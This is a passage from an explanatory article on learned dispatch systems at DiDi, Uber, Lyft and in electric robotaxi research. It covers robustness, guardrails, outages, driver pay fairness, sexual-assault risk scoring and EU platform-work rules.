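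The paper that best fits this description is by Jacobsen, Kulcsár and Lindman (2025), in *Combined Stochastic and Robust Optimization for Electric Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand*. Two of the three authors have posts at Volvo Cars. Their system plans where empty cars should go and when they should charge:

1. A neural network forecasts demand and the availability of chargers as a range of possible futures, each with a probability.
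2. The system arranges these futures in a branching tree and merges similar branches to keep the problem manageable.
3. An optimiser finds a plan that works well on average across the tree.
4. The fleet carries out the first step, and the system plans again with new information.

The optimiser plans for the worst case in travel times and energy use, so that a car doesn't run out of charge if traffic is heavy. For demand, it weighs the chance of a rush, say 10%, against the cost of keeping extra cars nearby, whereas a worst-case planner would prepare as if the rush were certain.

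In simulations of San Francisco and Chicago based on taxi data, Jacobsen and colleagues cut median waiting times by up to 36% and electricity costs by more than 35% compared with simpler planning methods. But their method forecasts and then plans, so the results don't show that training a reinforcement learning policy on worst-case demand works. Jacobsen's thesis, *Stochastic and Learning-Based Control Strategies for Electric Autonomous Mobility Systems*, treats optimisation and learning as complementary, with the choice between them depending on how detailed the problem is and how fast it needs an answer.

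Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch*, do train a policy against shifted demand and travel times. Theirs is an actor-critic method for a fleet of electric cars. At each training step, a search procedure looks for a change to the recorded conditions that would make the future worse, and the critic learns from the changed conditions:

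$$y = r - \lambda\rho + \min_{\xi}\Big[\gamma^{d(\xi)}\, V\big(s'(\xi)\big) + \lambda\, D(\xi, \hat\xi)\Big].$$

Here $y$ is the value the critic learns to predict, $r$ is the immediate reward, $\hat\xi$ is the recorded demand and travel times, and $\xi$ is a changed version of them. $D$ measures how far $\xi$ is from $\hat\xi$, $\rho$ is how much change is allowed, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving away from the record. The action takes $d$ time steps. Moving demand to a neighbouring zone counts as a smaller change than moving it across the city.

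Suppose the discounted future is worth \$100 under the recorded conditions, \$90 after a small change with a distance of 0.1, and \$70 after a large one with a distance of 1. With $\lambda$ at 40, the three sums in the brackets are 100, 94 and 110, so the search picks the small change, which has the lowest sum. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the method then subtracts 12 from 94, and the critic learns from a future worth \$82 plus the immediate reward. During training, $\lambda$ rises if the search keeps choosing changes larger than a set target.

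In a simulation with 1,000 cars and New York taxi trips, the method earned a net profit of \$1.22 million. A greedy dispatcher earned \$0.58 million, and three other learned methods earned between \$0.63 million and \$0.70 million. The one closest in design, an ordinary actor-critic method, lacks both the worst-case training and the optimiser that turns the network's proposals into feasible assignments. The profit comparison therefore can't separate their effects, and the optimiser alone could account for much of the difference.

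The test was also mild. Nguyen and colleagues trained on the first 24 days of their data and tested on the following seven, which probably resembled the training days much more than a lockdown would. The search for bad conditions also has a limited range. Widening it would cover larger shocks but could make the policy overcautious, a problem Nguyen and colleagues point out in earlier worst-case methods.

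### Uber's automatic down-weighting

Uber's remedy is simpler. When the value model becomes less accurate, the matching system relies on it less.

Uber measures the model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with drivers' later earnings, grouped by broad area and time, using measures such as correlation. Engineers set thresholds in advance, and the model's influence falls as its accuracy does, so no one has to watch each city.

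Uber doesn't publish the formula, but an example shows the effect of reducing the model's weight. Suppose match A scores 20 on pickup time and other ordinary measures, and the model adds 12 because of its destination. Match B scores 26, and the model adds 2. At full weight, A wins 32 to 28. At half weight, B wins 27 to 26. At zero, the dispatcher would use only the ordinary measures, which still reflect where drivers and riders are now.

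The rule can catch a problem too late because a driver's later earnings take hours to appear. Uber names this delay as one of its main remaining challenges. If the values are wrong at 6 pm, the evening rush may be over before the comparison shows it.

Correlation can also miss an error that affects every area in the same way. If the model predicts \$80, \$60 and \$40 for three areas where drivers now earn \$40, \$30 and \$20, the correlation is perfect, but the model predicts twice the actual gain from moving between areas. The dispatcher then gives too much weight to destinations and too little to pickups. A measure of the average error would catch this. The broad groups could also hide a fault around a single station.

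Uber has separate tools that look for anomalies, and dashboards for its engineers. Uber gives no example of the rule taking effect, so the only evidence for the rule is its design.

### Thin data at the start of the day

DiDi's 2022 dispatcher starts every location at a value of zero and updates the values as orders arrive, so the first trips have an outsized effect. If the first trip from a railway station pays \$30 and the learning rate is 0.1, the station's value rises to \$3, while a hospital with no trips yet stays at zero. The dispatcher then favors trips to the station, even if drivers would earn just as much at the hospital.

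Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that this kind of learning can produce many cancelled assignments in the early hours. They offer this as an explanation for simulated results in the city with the highest cancellation rate, where the new dispatcher raised the number of orders answered by 3.5%, compared with 8.3% for CVNet, which uses values learned in advance.

The evidence is weaker than the explanation suggests. In the same simulations, the new dispatcher completed more orders than CVNet, with gains of 1.6% and 1.1%. CVNet's 8.3% also varied widely over the three simulated days. We can't tell from daily averages whether the cancellations happened in the morning.

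The remedy was to rely mostly on fares early in the day and mostly on learned values later. In that city, the tuned weight on fares falls steadily over the day from 0.76 to 0.19, while the weight on learned values rises from 0.24 to 0.81. This makes sense when the values are unreliable at first. Oddly, the penalty on long pickups also rises over the day, from 0.22 to 0.55. Riders are more likely to cancel when the pickup is long, so if morning cancellations were the main problem, one would expect a stronger penalty in the morning.

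The team's filter, which DiDi couldn't deploy at scale, is meant to reduce cancellations by removing matches with a low chance of completion. It tries different cut-offs and scores each by the share of orders completed plus a tenth of the share answered. A strict cut-off can work at busy times, when there are many possible matches, but at 4 am it might remove the only driver available.

Starting each morning with yesterday's values, or with values learned offline, would avoid starting from scratch. But those values may be out of date, and DiDi had found offline values hard to maintain and blend in.

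### Areas the dispatcher stops learning about

Learned dispatchers influence the data they later learn from. Uber, for example, retrains its value estimates on trips it chose partly by using the previous estimates. This loop can improve the policy, but it can also preserve a mistake.

Suppose an unlucky week leaves an area with an estimated value of \$10 when the correct value is \$30. Trips to the area then get lower weights, so fewer drivers go there. With a learning rate of 0.1, 50 visits that each yielded the correct value would reduce the \$20 error to about 10 cents, but five would leave it at almost \$12.

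The loop partly corrects itself if riders keep ordering in the area. The few drivers who go there will find work quickly, and their earnings will raise the area's estimated value. But if cars come so rarely that riders give up on the app, demand will fall and the low estimate will become accurate. Retraining wouldn't raise it, because the new data would match the old estimate.

This worst version is plausible but undocumented. Poor estimates for places with few trips are a known problem, though, and Lyft addresses it by sharing information between neighbouring map squares. That works if the neighbours are similar, but it would undervalue a new hospital surrounded by quiet streets.

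A more direct remedy is to add an uncertainty bonus to each option's estimated reward, so that the program sometimes tries options it has little data on. EXHOLD, DiDi's module for delaying matches in Brazil, does this when it chooses how strongly to hold a driver-order pair. If one option has an estimated reward of 0.50 and a bonus of 0.02, and another has an estimated reward of 0.45 and a bonus of 0.10, EXHOLD picks the second because its total is 0.55 rather than 0.52. The bonus shrinks as data accumulate.

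The same idea could apply to neglected areas, but experimenting with areas costs more than experimenting with short delays because it sends drivers to places where they may earn little. A company could limit the cost by sending a driver to an uncertain area only when two matches are almost equally good. This rule would require a measure of the uncertainty in the company's value estimates, and Uber is exploring ways to produce one.

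### Objectives that leave something out

A dispatcher can follow its match weights exactly and still serve riders badly. DiDi avoided using fares alone as weights because the solver would then favour expensive orders whenever drivers were scarce.

If the solver used fares as weights, it could pass over the same cheap order many times within minutes. Suppose ten drivers become free in each batch, all able to reach every rider, and twelve new orders arrive, ten for more than \$15 and two for \$5. The solver serves the ten expensive orders and leaves the two cheap ones for the next batch, where ten new expensive orders again take all the drivers. If batches run every two seconds and riders give up after three minutes, a cheap order can be passed over 90 times in a row. DiDi avoided this hazard, which is not among its reported failures.

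One remedy is to increase an order's weight as the rider waits. If the weight rose by 10 cents per second, the \$5 order would overtake a new \$15 order after 100 seconds. DiDi's live test of its 2022 dispatcher had special rules for orders that had waited a very long time, which served a similar purpose.

Lyft's early version is a documented example of an incomplete model. It made poor matches "in a nontrivial number of cases." Azagirre and colleagues don't say how many or which complexities of the market were responsible, but they list several features that their simplified account leaves out. Lyft can assign a driver to a new rider before the current trip ends, or swap a driver from one rider to another, and many drivers can serve several types of ride.

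Such features could lead to bad matches. Suppose the only large car in an area can take either a solo rider now or a family of six two minutes later. If the value function ignores car type, the dispatch system may assign the car to the solo rider and leave none that fits the family. Lyft's final value function accounts for vehicle type.

### Prices and bonuses that distort the reward

The fare that the dispatcher learns from comes from other software. At DiDi, dynamic pricing and marketing promotions both affect it, and a promotion may apply only to certain places or customers. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues limit the distortion with their rolling average of fares in each starting area, $S$, which every new order updates:

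$$S \leftarrow \beta S + (1-\beta)\,\text{price}.$$

Suppose fares in an area are usually \$10 and surge pricing raises them to \$15. If $\beta$ is 0.9, the first surge fare raises the moving average only to \$10.50. After ten such trips it is \$13.26, and after twenty it is \$14.39. A busy area could reach that point before the surge ends, so the average protects the values from a few odd fares better than from a long surge. A $\beta$ closer to 1 would slow the response to the surge, but also to a permanent fare increase.

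The distortion can also run the other way. If the dispatcher moves more drivers to a district with high prices, the shortage eases, prices fall, and the district becomes less valuable. The platform wants this, but if the dispatch and pricing programs react with a delay, they could send too many cars, then too few. Azagirre and colleagues report that many teams at Lyft had to agree before the launch, because the dispatcher learns from any change around it and can affect other parts of the company.

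### Drivers who decline and drivers who game the system

Drivers routinely refuse offers, which delays riders. Ekbatani and colleagues explain that Lyft can't send a driver another offer while one is still on the screen. A driver who ignores an offer may therefore be unavailable for ten or twenty seconds while the rider waits for the next attempt. If each driver accepts 60% of offers, 40% of riders need a second offer and 16% need a third.

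Offering the ride to three drivers at once would raise the chance of at least one acceptance to 93.6%, assuming the drivers decide independently. Lyft's proposed design limits how many drivers can receive the same ride and adds a driver only if the expected benefit is large enough. It can give the ride to the first driver who accepts, which is faster, or wait for all the replies and choose the best match.

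A dispatcher that learns which drivers refuse trips may encourage more refusals. Suppose two drivers are equally close to an \$8 trip, and the model predicts a 90% chance that the first will accept and a 30% chance that the second will. It sends the trip to the first. The second driver, who often declines low-fare trips, now gets fewer of them and has more time free for higher-fare ones. If other drivers notice, more of them may start declining, so the model's predictions would change the behaviour they were meant to predict. This effect is inferred from how the dispatcher works, and confirming it would need evidence from a live platform.

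Some drivers have manipulated prices. In 2019, drivers at Reagan National Airport near Washington told the local television station WJLA that they went offline together to create an artificial shortage. Whatever the effect on fares that day, behaviour like this can distort a value function, which would reflect a real increase in earnings but not its cause.

False locations are another known form of abuse, and they could corrupt learned values as well as individual matches. Lyft's system updates the value of an idle driver's location after each matching cycle, about every four seconds. Twenty drivers who falsely appeared to be waiting in one place could produce 18,000 idle updates in an hour. Each update would lower the estimate only slightly, but together they could make a good area look poor. The false locations would also make drivers seem plentiful there, so the system might send fewer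 real cars.

Platforms can check for impossible movements, keep suspicious records out of the training data, and limit how much any one driver can affect a value. Phone locations are often wrong near tall buildings and in tunnels, so a strict filter would discard honest drivers' data in districts where many trips begin.

### EXHOLD: guardrails around a learned decision

EXHOLD shows how a company can limit a learned model's influence without removing the model. A guardrail is a limit that applies to the system no matter what the model recommends.

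The model sorts driver-order pairs into four tiers, numbered 0 to 3, and a separate optimisation sets the delay for each tier. Pairs in tier 0 go ahead immediately, and each higher tier waits at least as long as the one below it, up to a maximum of 30 seconds. The delay applies only to that driver-order pair, so the rider can still get another driver in the meantime.

Liu and colleagues set the holding times by looking at the past week's trips. The most important guardrail limits needless holds, meaning delays to pairs that would have led to a completed trip anyway:

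$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i\,F_i(x_i) \le 0.01, \qquad 0 \le x_1 \le x_2 \le x_3 \le 30 \text{ seconds}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the holding time for tier $i$, $p_i$ is the share of completed trips in that tier, and $F_i(x_i)$ is the fraction of those trips that the hold would affect. Suppose tiers 1, 2 and 3 contain 4%, 3% and 2% of completed trips, and their holds would affect 2.5%, 10% and 30% of those trips, respectively. The holds would therefore affect 0.1% + 0.3% + 0.6% = 1% of all completed trips, which is exactly the limit. A longer hold for tier 3 would require a shorter one in another tier.

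The result is a table of four holding times, which DiDi recalculates every week. Engineers can read it, keep earlier versions and restore one without retraining the model. They can also make the system more cautious by lowering the 1% limit. The table has a large practical advantage over a network that outputs a holding time directly, because engineers can see the longest possible delay without having to interpret a network.

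However, the limit applies to last week's average. Suppose 10% of completed trips start in quiet areas and 8% of those have a needless hold, compared with 0.2% elsewhere. The overall rate is then 0.98%, which is within the limit. EXHOLD holds pairs more often late at night and in areas with few orders, so riders there could wait longer even when the average is within the limit.

The model's reward has its own safeguards. The published example values combine a basic score for each outcome with a multiplier for the tier:

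| Outcome | Reward in tier 0 | Reward in tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trip completed | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Rider cancels before a driver accepts | −0.60 | −0.78 |
| Rider cancels after acceptance | −1.20 | −1.92 |
| Driver cancels after acceptance | −0.80 | −1.09 |
| No response or other outcome | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Liu and colleagues say that the multipliers should give the higher tiers extra credit for filtering out bad matches. The published values don't do this. For any given outcome, tier 3's reward is no higher than tier 0's, so a hold can increase the reward only by changing the outcome. Suppose a pair has a 50% chance of completion without a hold, and every failure is a rider cancellation after acceptance. The expected reward is then −0.10, leaving out a small term for waiting times. In tier 3, the chance of completion would have to rise to about 74% to match that. The values therefore discourage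 long holds, which is cautious.

Live tests confirmed that the details of the reward matter. When the team removed only the multipliers, the completion rate fell by 0.47% relative to DiDi's old rules. When it removed only the waiting term, completion barely changed and driver income fell by 0.29%. More moderate changes, which altered the balance between penalties for riders' and drivers' cancellations, did less damage. Completion still rose by 0.25% or 0.33%, compared with 0.49% for the full system.

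The team trained the model partly in a simulator, where it could exploit errors that don't exist in the real market. To keep the training stable, they alternately trained the part that chooses tiers and the network that describes the situation, keeping one fixed while the other learned. This prevents sudden changes in how the model sorts pairs, but it can't correct a false assumption in the simulator.

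DiDi monitors the share of pairs in each tier. If tier 3 normally holds 5% of pairs and suddenly jumps to 30%, a broken data feed is a likely cause, and an alert can go out before enough trips finish to show the damage. DiDi also monitors holding times, compliance with the 1% limit and the main service figures. Alarms and rollback are automatic.

The p-values from the five-city test in Brazil help to show which of the changes could be due to chance.

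| Measure | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Trip completion rate | +0.49% | 0.003 |
| Driver income | +0.50% | 0.0001 |
| Driver acceptance rate | +0.48% | 0.026 |
| Rider cancellations before acceptance | −1.95% | 0.004 |
| Rider cancellations after acceptance | −1.99% | 0.005 |
| Driver cancellations after acceptance | −0.92% | 0.213 |
| Time from request to acceptance | −1.80% | 0.046 |

The system delays matches, yet it shortened the time to acceptance, probably because a short hold can avoid a much longer delay from an offer that a driver would have refused. This result is less certain than the rise in driver income, because its p-value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05 and the team tested ten measures. The fall in driver cancellations could easily be due to chance.

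Completion rose in all five cities, by between 0.35% and 0.60%. The test period included Christmas and New Year's Eve, but the combined results don't show how the system did on those days.

The results also measure EXHOLD as a whole, so they don't show what the alarms or the rollback contributed. Liu and colleagues describe no incident in which either stopped a failure. The strongest evidence for the calculated holding times is still the poor live performance of the fixed 10- and 30-second holds.

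### When central dispatch goes down

On the night of 27 November 2023, DiDi's service failed across China. Many riders couldn't order a car and drivers couldn't take orders, and the company restored its services over the following day. DiDi provisionally attributed the failure to a fault in underlying system software and denied rumours of a cyberattack.

That explanation points to the computing infrastructure and doesn't involve the learned parts of the dispatcher. The symptoms also fit, because bad values would normally send the wrong car to a rider, whereas in this case much of the app stopped working.

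Learning could still contribute to an outage in other circumstances. Each model adds components that can fail, such as a feed of driver locations or a service that looks up values, and the solver has only about two seconds between batches. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues reduce this risk by separating matching from updating the values. Matching runs every two seconds with the latest available values, while the heavier updates run every ten seconds on another part of the system. If an update is late, dispatch can continue with slightly older values.

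The electric-fleet system of Nguyen and colleagues gives its solver three seconds and uses the best valid assignment found by then. If there is none, it uses a simple greedy rule. A ride-hailing company could similarly handle a failure of its value service by setting the learned part of every match weight to zero and dispatching on pickup time alone.

These fallbacks help only while the rest of the platform is running. If phones can't reach the company's servers, neither the nearest-car rule nor a learned policy can dispatch cars. Preventing that kind of outage takes ordinary reliability work, such as releasing software changes one region at a time and keeping a backup system ready.

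## Who gains, who loses and who can object?

Companies report the effects of new dispatchers as totals and averages, which can rise even when some drivers and districts lose. Suppose ten drivers each earn \$100 a day, and under a new policy eight of them earn \$105 and two earn \$85. Total income rises 1%, from \$1,000 to \$1,010, which is a typical gain in live tests. But the two drivers who now earn \$85 have lost 15% of their income.

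The same can happen to riders. Suppose a city centre has 900 orders a day and a suburb has 100, and the old dispatcher completes 80% of the orders in each. A new one completes 83% in the centre and 65% in the suburb. Completed orders rise from 800 to 812, so a live test would show a 1.5% gain. DiDi's 2022 test had a similar split between cities, which is visible only because the company published results for each city. Those citywide averages would not show a loss in a single district.

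It also matters whether the same drivers lose every day. If the two \$85 days fell on different drivers at random, everyone would average \$101 and gain. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes how Sühr and colleagues built this idea into matching in 2019. Their "parity fairness" gives all drivers almost the same total over time, while "proportional fairness" gives them almost the same total per hour of active time. A driver who earns \$800 in 40 hours and one who earns \$400 in 20 hours are treated equally under proportional fairness but not under parity fairness. Proportional fairness seems to suit ride-hailing better because drivers choose their own hours.

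Sühr and colleagues tested their method on data from 1,462 drivers in an Asian city. Optimising for drivers and riders together made drivers' incomes more equal. It also shortened riders' waits, because drivers happened to end up in better positions for later requests.

### Do advantage weights help worse-off drivers?

Qin and colleagues argue that DiDi's match weights improve fairness because they can favour drivers in poor locations. A small example shows where this argument fails.

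Driver A has earned \$180 today and is in a suburb with a value of 40. Driver B has earned \$60 and is downtown, where the value is 60. Both are free and equally close to a \$20 order that ends in a place with a value of 50. Ignoring discounting, A's weight is 20 + 50 − 40 = 30 and B's is 20 + 50 − 60 = 10, so A gets the order.

| | A's expected total for the day | B's expected total for the day | Gap | Both drivers |
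|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order goes to A | \$250 | \$120 | \$130 | \$370 |
| Order goes to B | \$220 | \$130 | \$90 | \$350 |

The formula selects the driver who was already well ahead because it compensates for a bad location at that moment, not for low earnings that day.

The effect also depends on having spare drivers, but Qin and colleagues write that open orders often outnumber free drivers. Drivers also have to be near an order to benefit, so having the lowest location value in the city doesn't help someone parked where nobody is requesting a car. DiDi's argument is therefore correct for a particular kind of batch, but it's a weak guarantee of fair incomes.

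### A fairness rule and its price

*Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* (2023) proposes a rule that does consider past income. It adds a term to each match score that pushes drivers' incomes towards the average. In slightly simplified form, the new weight for order $i$ and driver $j$ is

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij} + \delta\,(\bar z - z_j)\,R_i.$$

Here $z_j$ is the driver's income so far as a fraction of the highest earner's, $\bar z$ is the average of these fractions, $R_i$ is the value of the order, and $\delta$ sets how much fairness counts. The rule only changes the score, so a company could add it to a learned match weight without retraining the value function.

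Suppose the highest earner has made \$200 and the average scaled income is 0.6. A's scaled income is then 0.9 and B's is 0.3. With $\delta$ at 2, A's weight falls from 30 to 18 and B's rises from 10 to 22, so B gets the order. This costs the \$20 difference shown in the last column of the table. With $\delta$ at 1, A would still win by 24 to 16. A milder variant helps drivers with below-average incomes without penalising the others. With $\delta$ at 2, it would leave A at 30 and raise B to 22, so A would keep the order.

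*Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare* (2020) gives a matching method with separate settings for profit and fairness. The method guarantees fractions of the best possible profit and the best possible fairness that add up to 0.46, for example 23% of each. The guarantee is low because it has to hold even for the worst possible sequence of orders. In experiments on real trip data, the method did far better than its guarantee.

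Dispatch can sometimes make drivers' incomes fairer and raise the average too. *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality* (2019) simulates cities with different patterns of travel and compares three ways of choosing a driver: the nearest, a random one within a radius, and one chosen by both distance and low earnings so far. Where riders mostly travel outwards, the third method did both, because it was more likely to pick drivers stranded on the outskirts who would otherwise have sat idle. A learned value function already favours some of those drivers, so a company that uses one may gain less from this method than a company that sends the nearest car.

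Companies could also keep the matching as it is and redistribute drivers' income afterwards. *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling* (2021) has each driver pay a percentage of their income into a pool for redistribution. If A and B each paid in 10% of their \$180 and \$60 and split the pool equally, they would have \$174 and \$66. But an equal split would move money from people who work long hours to people who don't, and A might reasonably object. Other researchers have built income fairness into repositioning and multi-agent reinforcement learning, according to *Fair and Efficient Ridesharing* (2024).

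Fairness between districts is harder to write into a match weight than fairness between drivers, because a driver's income depends only on that driver's own trips, while the service in a district depends on what many cars do. Drivers can also game income rules. A driver who declines every low-fare trip has a low income, so a dispatcher using the formula above would offer that driver better ones. Counting the value of the trips a driver was offered, including those declined, would reduce this problem. The experiments with recorded trips and simulated cities can't show how real drivers would respond.

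### What happened to Uber drivers' pay

The best outside evidence on pay comes from records that drivers demanded about themselves. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024. The Oxford-led team worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers get their data under data protection law.

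The team compared pay before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which began in London in early 2023. Uber had previously kept a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. Under the new system, the rider's price and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip.

The result depends on what counts as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a trip to the drop-off, while a British employment tribunal also counted time spent waiting for requests. The figures below are adjusted for inflation but don't subtract fuel, insurance or other costs. The last row is an approximation calculated from the first two.

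| | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Hourly pay, pickups and trips only | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Share of time on pickups and trips | 60% | 53% | −7 points |

Most of the fall in hourly pay therefore came from waiting. If drivers had stayed busy 60% of the time, their hourly pay would have fallen by 66 pence, to about £21.54, instead of by £3.14.

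The data can't show that the dispatcher caused drivers' extra waiting. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited too many new drivers. Riders also paid higher prices, which would have discouraged some of them, as Hall, Horton and Knoepfle found after Uber's earlier fare increases. Either change could lengthen drivers' waits without any change to the matching software. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting, because demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed too.

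The evidence on Uber's cut is stronger, because the cut follows directly from the prices. The average stayed at 25%, as Uber has said, but the median rose to 29%, and on some trips the cut exceeded 50%. On others, Uber paid the driver more than the rider paid. Uber tended to take a larger share of expensive trips, and drivers earned less per minute on them. Before its other costs, Uber kept 38% more per hour of driving than it did from 2020 to early 2022.

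Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole two-year period, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Their average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one for all drivers, but the printed figures show a smaller one, perhaps because only the figures for all drivers are adjusted for inflation.

The drivers who did better tended to accept more trip offers. At a workshop, one driver wondered whether the system ignored drivers who had just rejected a couple of jobs. The pattern fits that suspicion, but it could also arise simply because drivers who accept more trips spend less time waiting. The difference was small, and the team treats this part of the analysis as exploratory.

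Pay also became harder to predict. The researchers trained a model on each year's trips and tested it on the next year's, using R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but the one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, so what drivers had learned about good trips was then of little use. The model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, which suggests that the new system had patterns drivers could learn in time.

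The 258 volunteers are a small part of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and drivers with a grievance may have been more likely to volunteer. *FairFare* (2025), a project that collects data for American labour organisers, covers 76,625 rides from an even smaller group of 45 drivers. On average, customers paid \$24.71 and drivers received \$13.60 plus \$2.82 in tips. Base pay was about 55% of the price, though the remainder also includes fees.

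To judge the dispatcher itself, researchers would need to know which drivers were free when each order came in, how the software scored them and which ones it passed over. A driver's own records contain the trips the driver received, but not the other drivers' scores.

### Predicting dangerous pairings

A match can also put someone in danger. The Star's *Uber’s festering sexual assault problem* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes Uber's Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch (S-RAD), which scores possible pairings of riders and drivers for the risk of sexual assault or misconduct. The reporting draws on internal documents, interviews with current and former employees, and court records, many of them sealed.

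Uber's data scientists found that sexual assaults were more common late at night, at weekends and after pickups near bars, and that the accused often had earlier complaints against them and low ratings. A 2017 presentation described a model with 43 predictors, including feedback about a "creepy driver" and the number of bars near the pickup. In a 2018 test in Los Angeles, the system "correctly anticipated 15% of sexual assaults" on Uber's basic service. By 2022, Uber had introduced it across the United States.

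A dispatcher can use such a score in two main ways. It can subtract a penalty from the match weight, or it can remove every pair above a threshold. Suppose the nearest driver has a weight of 17 and a risk score of 0.8, and a driver five minutes farther away has a weight of 12 and a risk score of 0.3. If the penalty is 5 times the risk score, the nearest driver still has the higher weight, 13 to 10.5. If it is 20 times the score, the other driver is ahead, 6 to 1, and the rider waits five minutes longer. A threshold of 0.7 would rule out the nearest driver even if no other driver were available and the rider had to stay outside the bar.

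Uber appears to have used several versions of both. The definitions in a form attached to *Pretrial Order No. 44* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) mention separate day and night thresholds, "downranking", blocking, and soft and hard filters. They don't show how often Uber used each one.

The dispute is mostly about what Uber should have done when a trip received a high risk score. According to the Times, a 2024 internal document noted that the system "still dispatched trips identified as high-risk." In *Uber’s record on safety is clear*, Nilles (2025), Uber's head of safety for the Americas, replied that using the score can reduce incidents overall but can't reliably predict what will happen on one trip. She wrote that blocking all late-night requests from bars would strand people, who might then drive drunk or walk home unsafely. Uber instead tries to find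 a better match, for example by pairing a new rider in a nightlife area with a driver who has good feedback and experience of such trips.

Nilles is right about individual trips. She puts the most serious reports at about one in 5 million trips. Suppose a model flagged the riskiest 1% of trips and those trips included 15% of the serious assaults. At that rate, 100 million trips would include 20 such assaults, 3 of them among the million flagged trips. A flagged trip would be 15 times as likely as the average trip to involve a serious assault, but 999,997 of the million would not involve one.

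But a dispatcher can choose a safer match without predicting that an assault will happen, by comparing the risk of each nearby driver and how much longer the rider would have to wait. The court's order of 1 May 2026 requires Uber to disclose data relevant to this comparison. For each case the order covers, Uber must give the trip's score and list the other available matches, with their scores, their waiting times or distances, and the drivers' gender or inferred gender. The order applies to new cases and at least 200 existing ones. The judge had also asked how Uber was preserving the S-RAD data, according to the *Stipulation re Extension of Time for Uber to Respond to Court Inquiry* (2026).

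The scale of the problem is also disputed. The Times found that 400,181 trips in the United States led to reports of sexual assault or misconduct between 2017 and 2022, while Uber had previously published 12,522 reports of serious assaults for those years. Nilles replied that most of the reports in the larger figure were about less serious behaviour, such as flirting or comments on someone's appearance. Nilles also said that Uber hadn't audited most of the reports and that there were 6.3 billion trips in the period. Uber employees have acknowledged that such incidents are probably underreported.

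Nilles also wrote that S-RAD had reduced the rate of assault and misconduct reports by 10%. She didn't explain in her post how Uber measured this. The court's form refers to a "holdout group" of trips on which Uber took no action based on the scores, which would allow a proper comparison. But Uber could learn little about the worst assaults this way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in something that happens once in 5 million trips, it would need more than 7 billion trips in each group, which is more than all its American trips in those six years. For the broader set of reports, about 23 million trips in each group would be enough.

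An Arizona jury heard about one of these scores in the case of a passenger who said that her driver had raped her in November 2023. According to JURIST's *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case* (2026), trial evidence showed that Uber's system had rated the trip 0.81 out of 1. The Independent reports that records showed Uber had flagged the ride as higher risk shortly before pickup but didn't warn the passenger.

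In February 2026 the jury awarded her \$8.5 million, holding Uber responsible because the driver had acted as the company's "apparent agent". Fortune (2026) contrasts this finding with Uber's long-standing position that it isn't liable for its contractors' misconduct. The jury rejected the claims of negligence and defective app design and awarded no punitive damages, as Courthouse News reports, and Uber called the verdict a win.

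Risk scores affect drivers too. Under the policy Nilles describes, new drivers would tend to get fewer late-night trips near bars, and an experienced driver could lose work because of a false complaint and never learn why. A driver's record affects the rating of every pairing that includes them, even though Nilles says S-RAD rates pairings and doesn't flag "high risk" drivers.

### Matching women with women

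Most victims of these assaults, among both riders and drivers, are women, and most of the accused are men. Uber found in its own trials that pairing women with women made rides much safer for both. Fear of assault kept women from driving for the company, especially at certain hours, so offering these pairings might bring in more women drivers.

Uber introduced a version in Saudi Arabia in 2019 but delayed it in the United States. The Times reports that executives worried about political reaction and discrimination lawsuits, which the company thought could cost more than \$100 million. They approved an American pilot for November 2024, then postponed it days after the presidential election. Nilles said Uber had needed time to work through the cultural and legal questions and build a reliable service. Uber announced tests in three cities in July 2025 and made the option available nationwide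 in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Expands Female Driver Option in US Amid Assault Complaints* (2026).

By then Uber also faced legal risk for not having offered the option. Top Class Actions (2025) reports that in 2025 the federal judge in the assault cases let claims about its absence proceed as a question of product design, comparing the feature to parental controls in other apps.

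A strict preference for women drivers removes pairs from the dispatcher's matching problem, and how much longer the rider waits depends on the share of drivers who are women. In the British pay study, that share was 4%. If pickup times halve when the number of free drivers quadruples, as in the earlier example of evenly spread cars, a rider who accepted only that 4% would wait five times as long, or 15 minutes instead of 3. A long wait outside at night carries its own risk. If a quarter of drivers were women, the wait would only double.

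Women-only matching has drawbacks for men too. If 20 of 100 free drivers were women who accepted only women, male riders would have 80 drivers to choose from and their pickups would take about 12% longer. Male drivers would lose the orders that specify a woman, which is the basis of the discrimination objection. The size of that loss is unclear, because women who specialise in these trips would leave other orders to men. Platforms would also have to decide who counts as a woman, and any that infer gender instead of asking will get some people wrong.

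### The right to an explanation

Drivers in the European Union already have some rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. The court treated automated ride assignment, fare setting and fraud scoring as decisions that significantly affect drivers, and told the companies to explain the logic behind them. It also found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts had been little more than symbolic.

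The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, goes further by explicitly covering software that affects people's access to work or the price of individual jobs. This includes ride-hailing dispatch software.

| Subject | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclose the main factors in automated decisions, their relative importance and how a worker's data or behaviour affects them |
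| Changes | Inform workers before changes that affect their working conditions |
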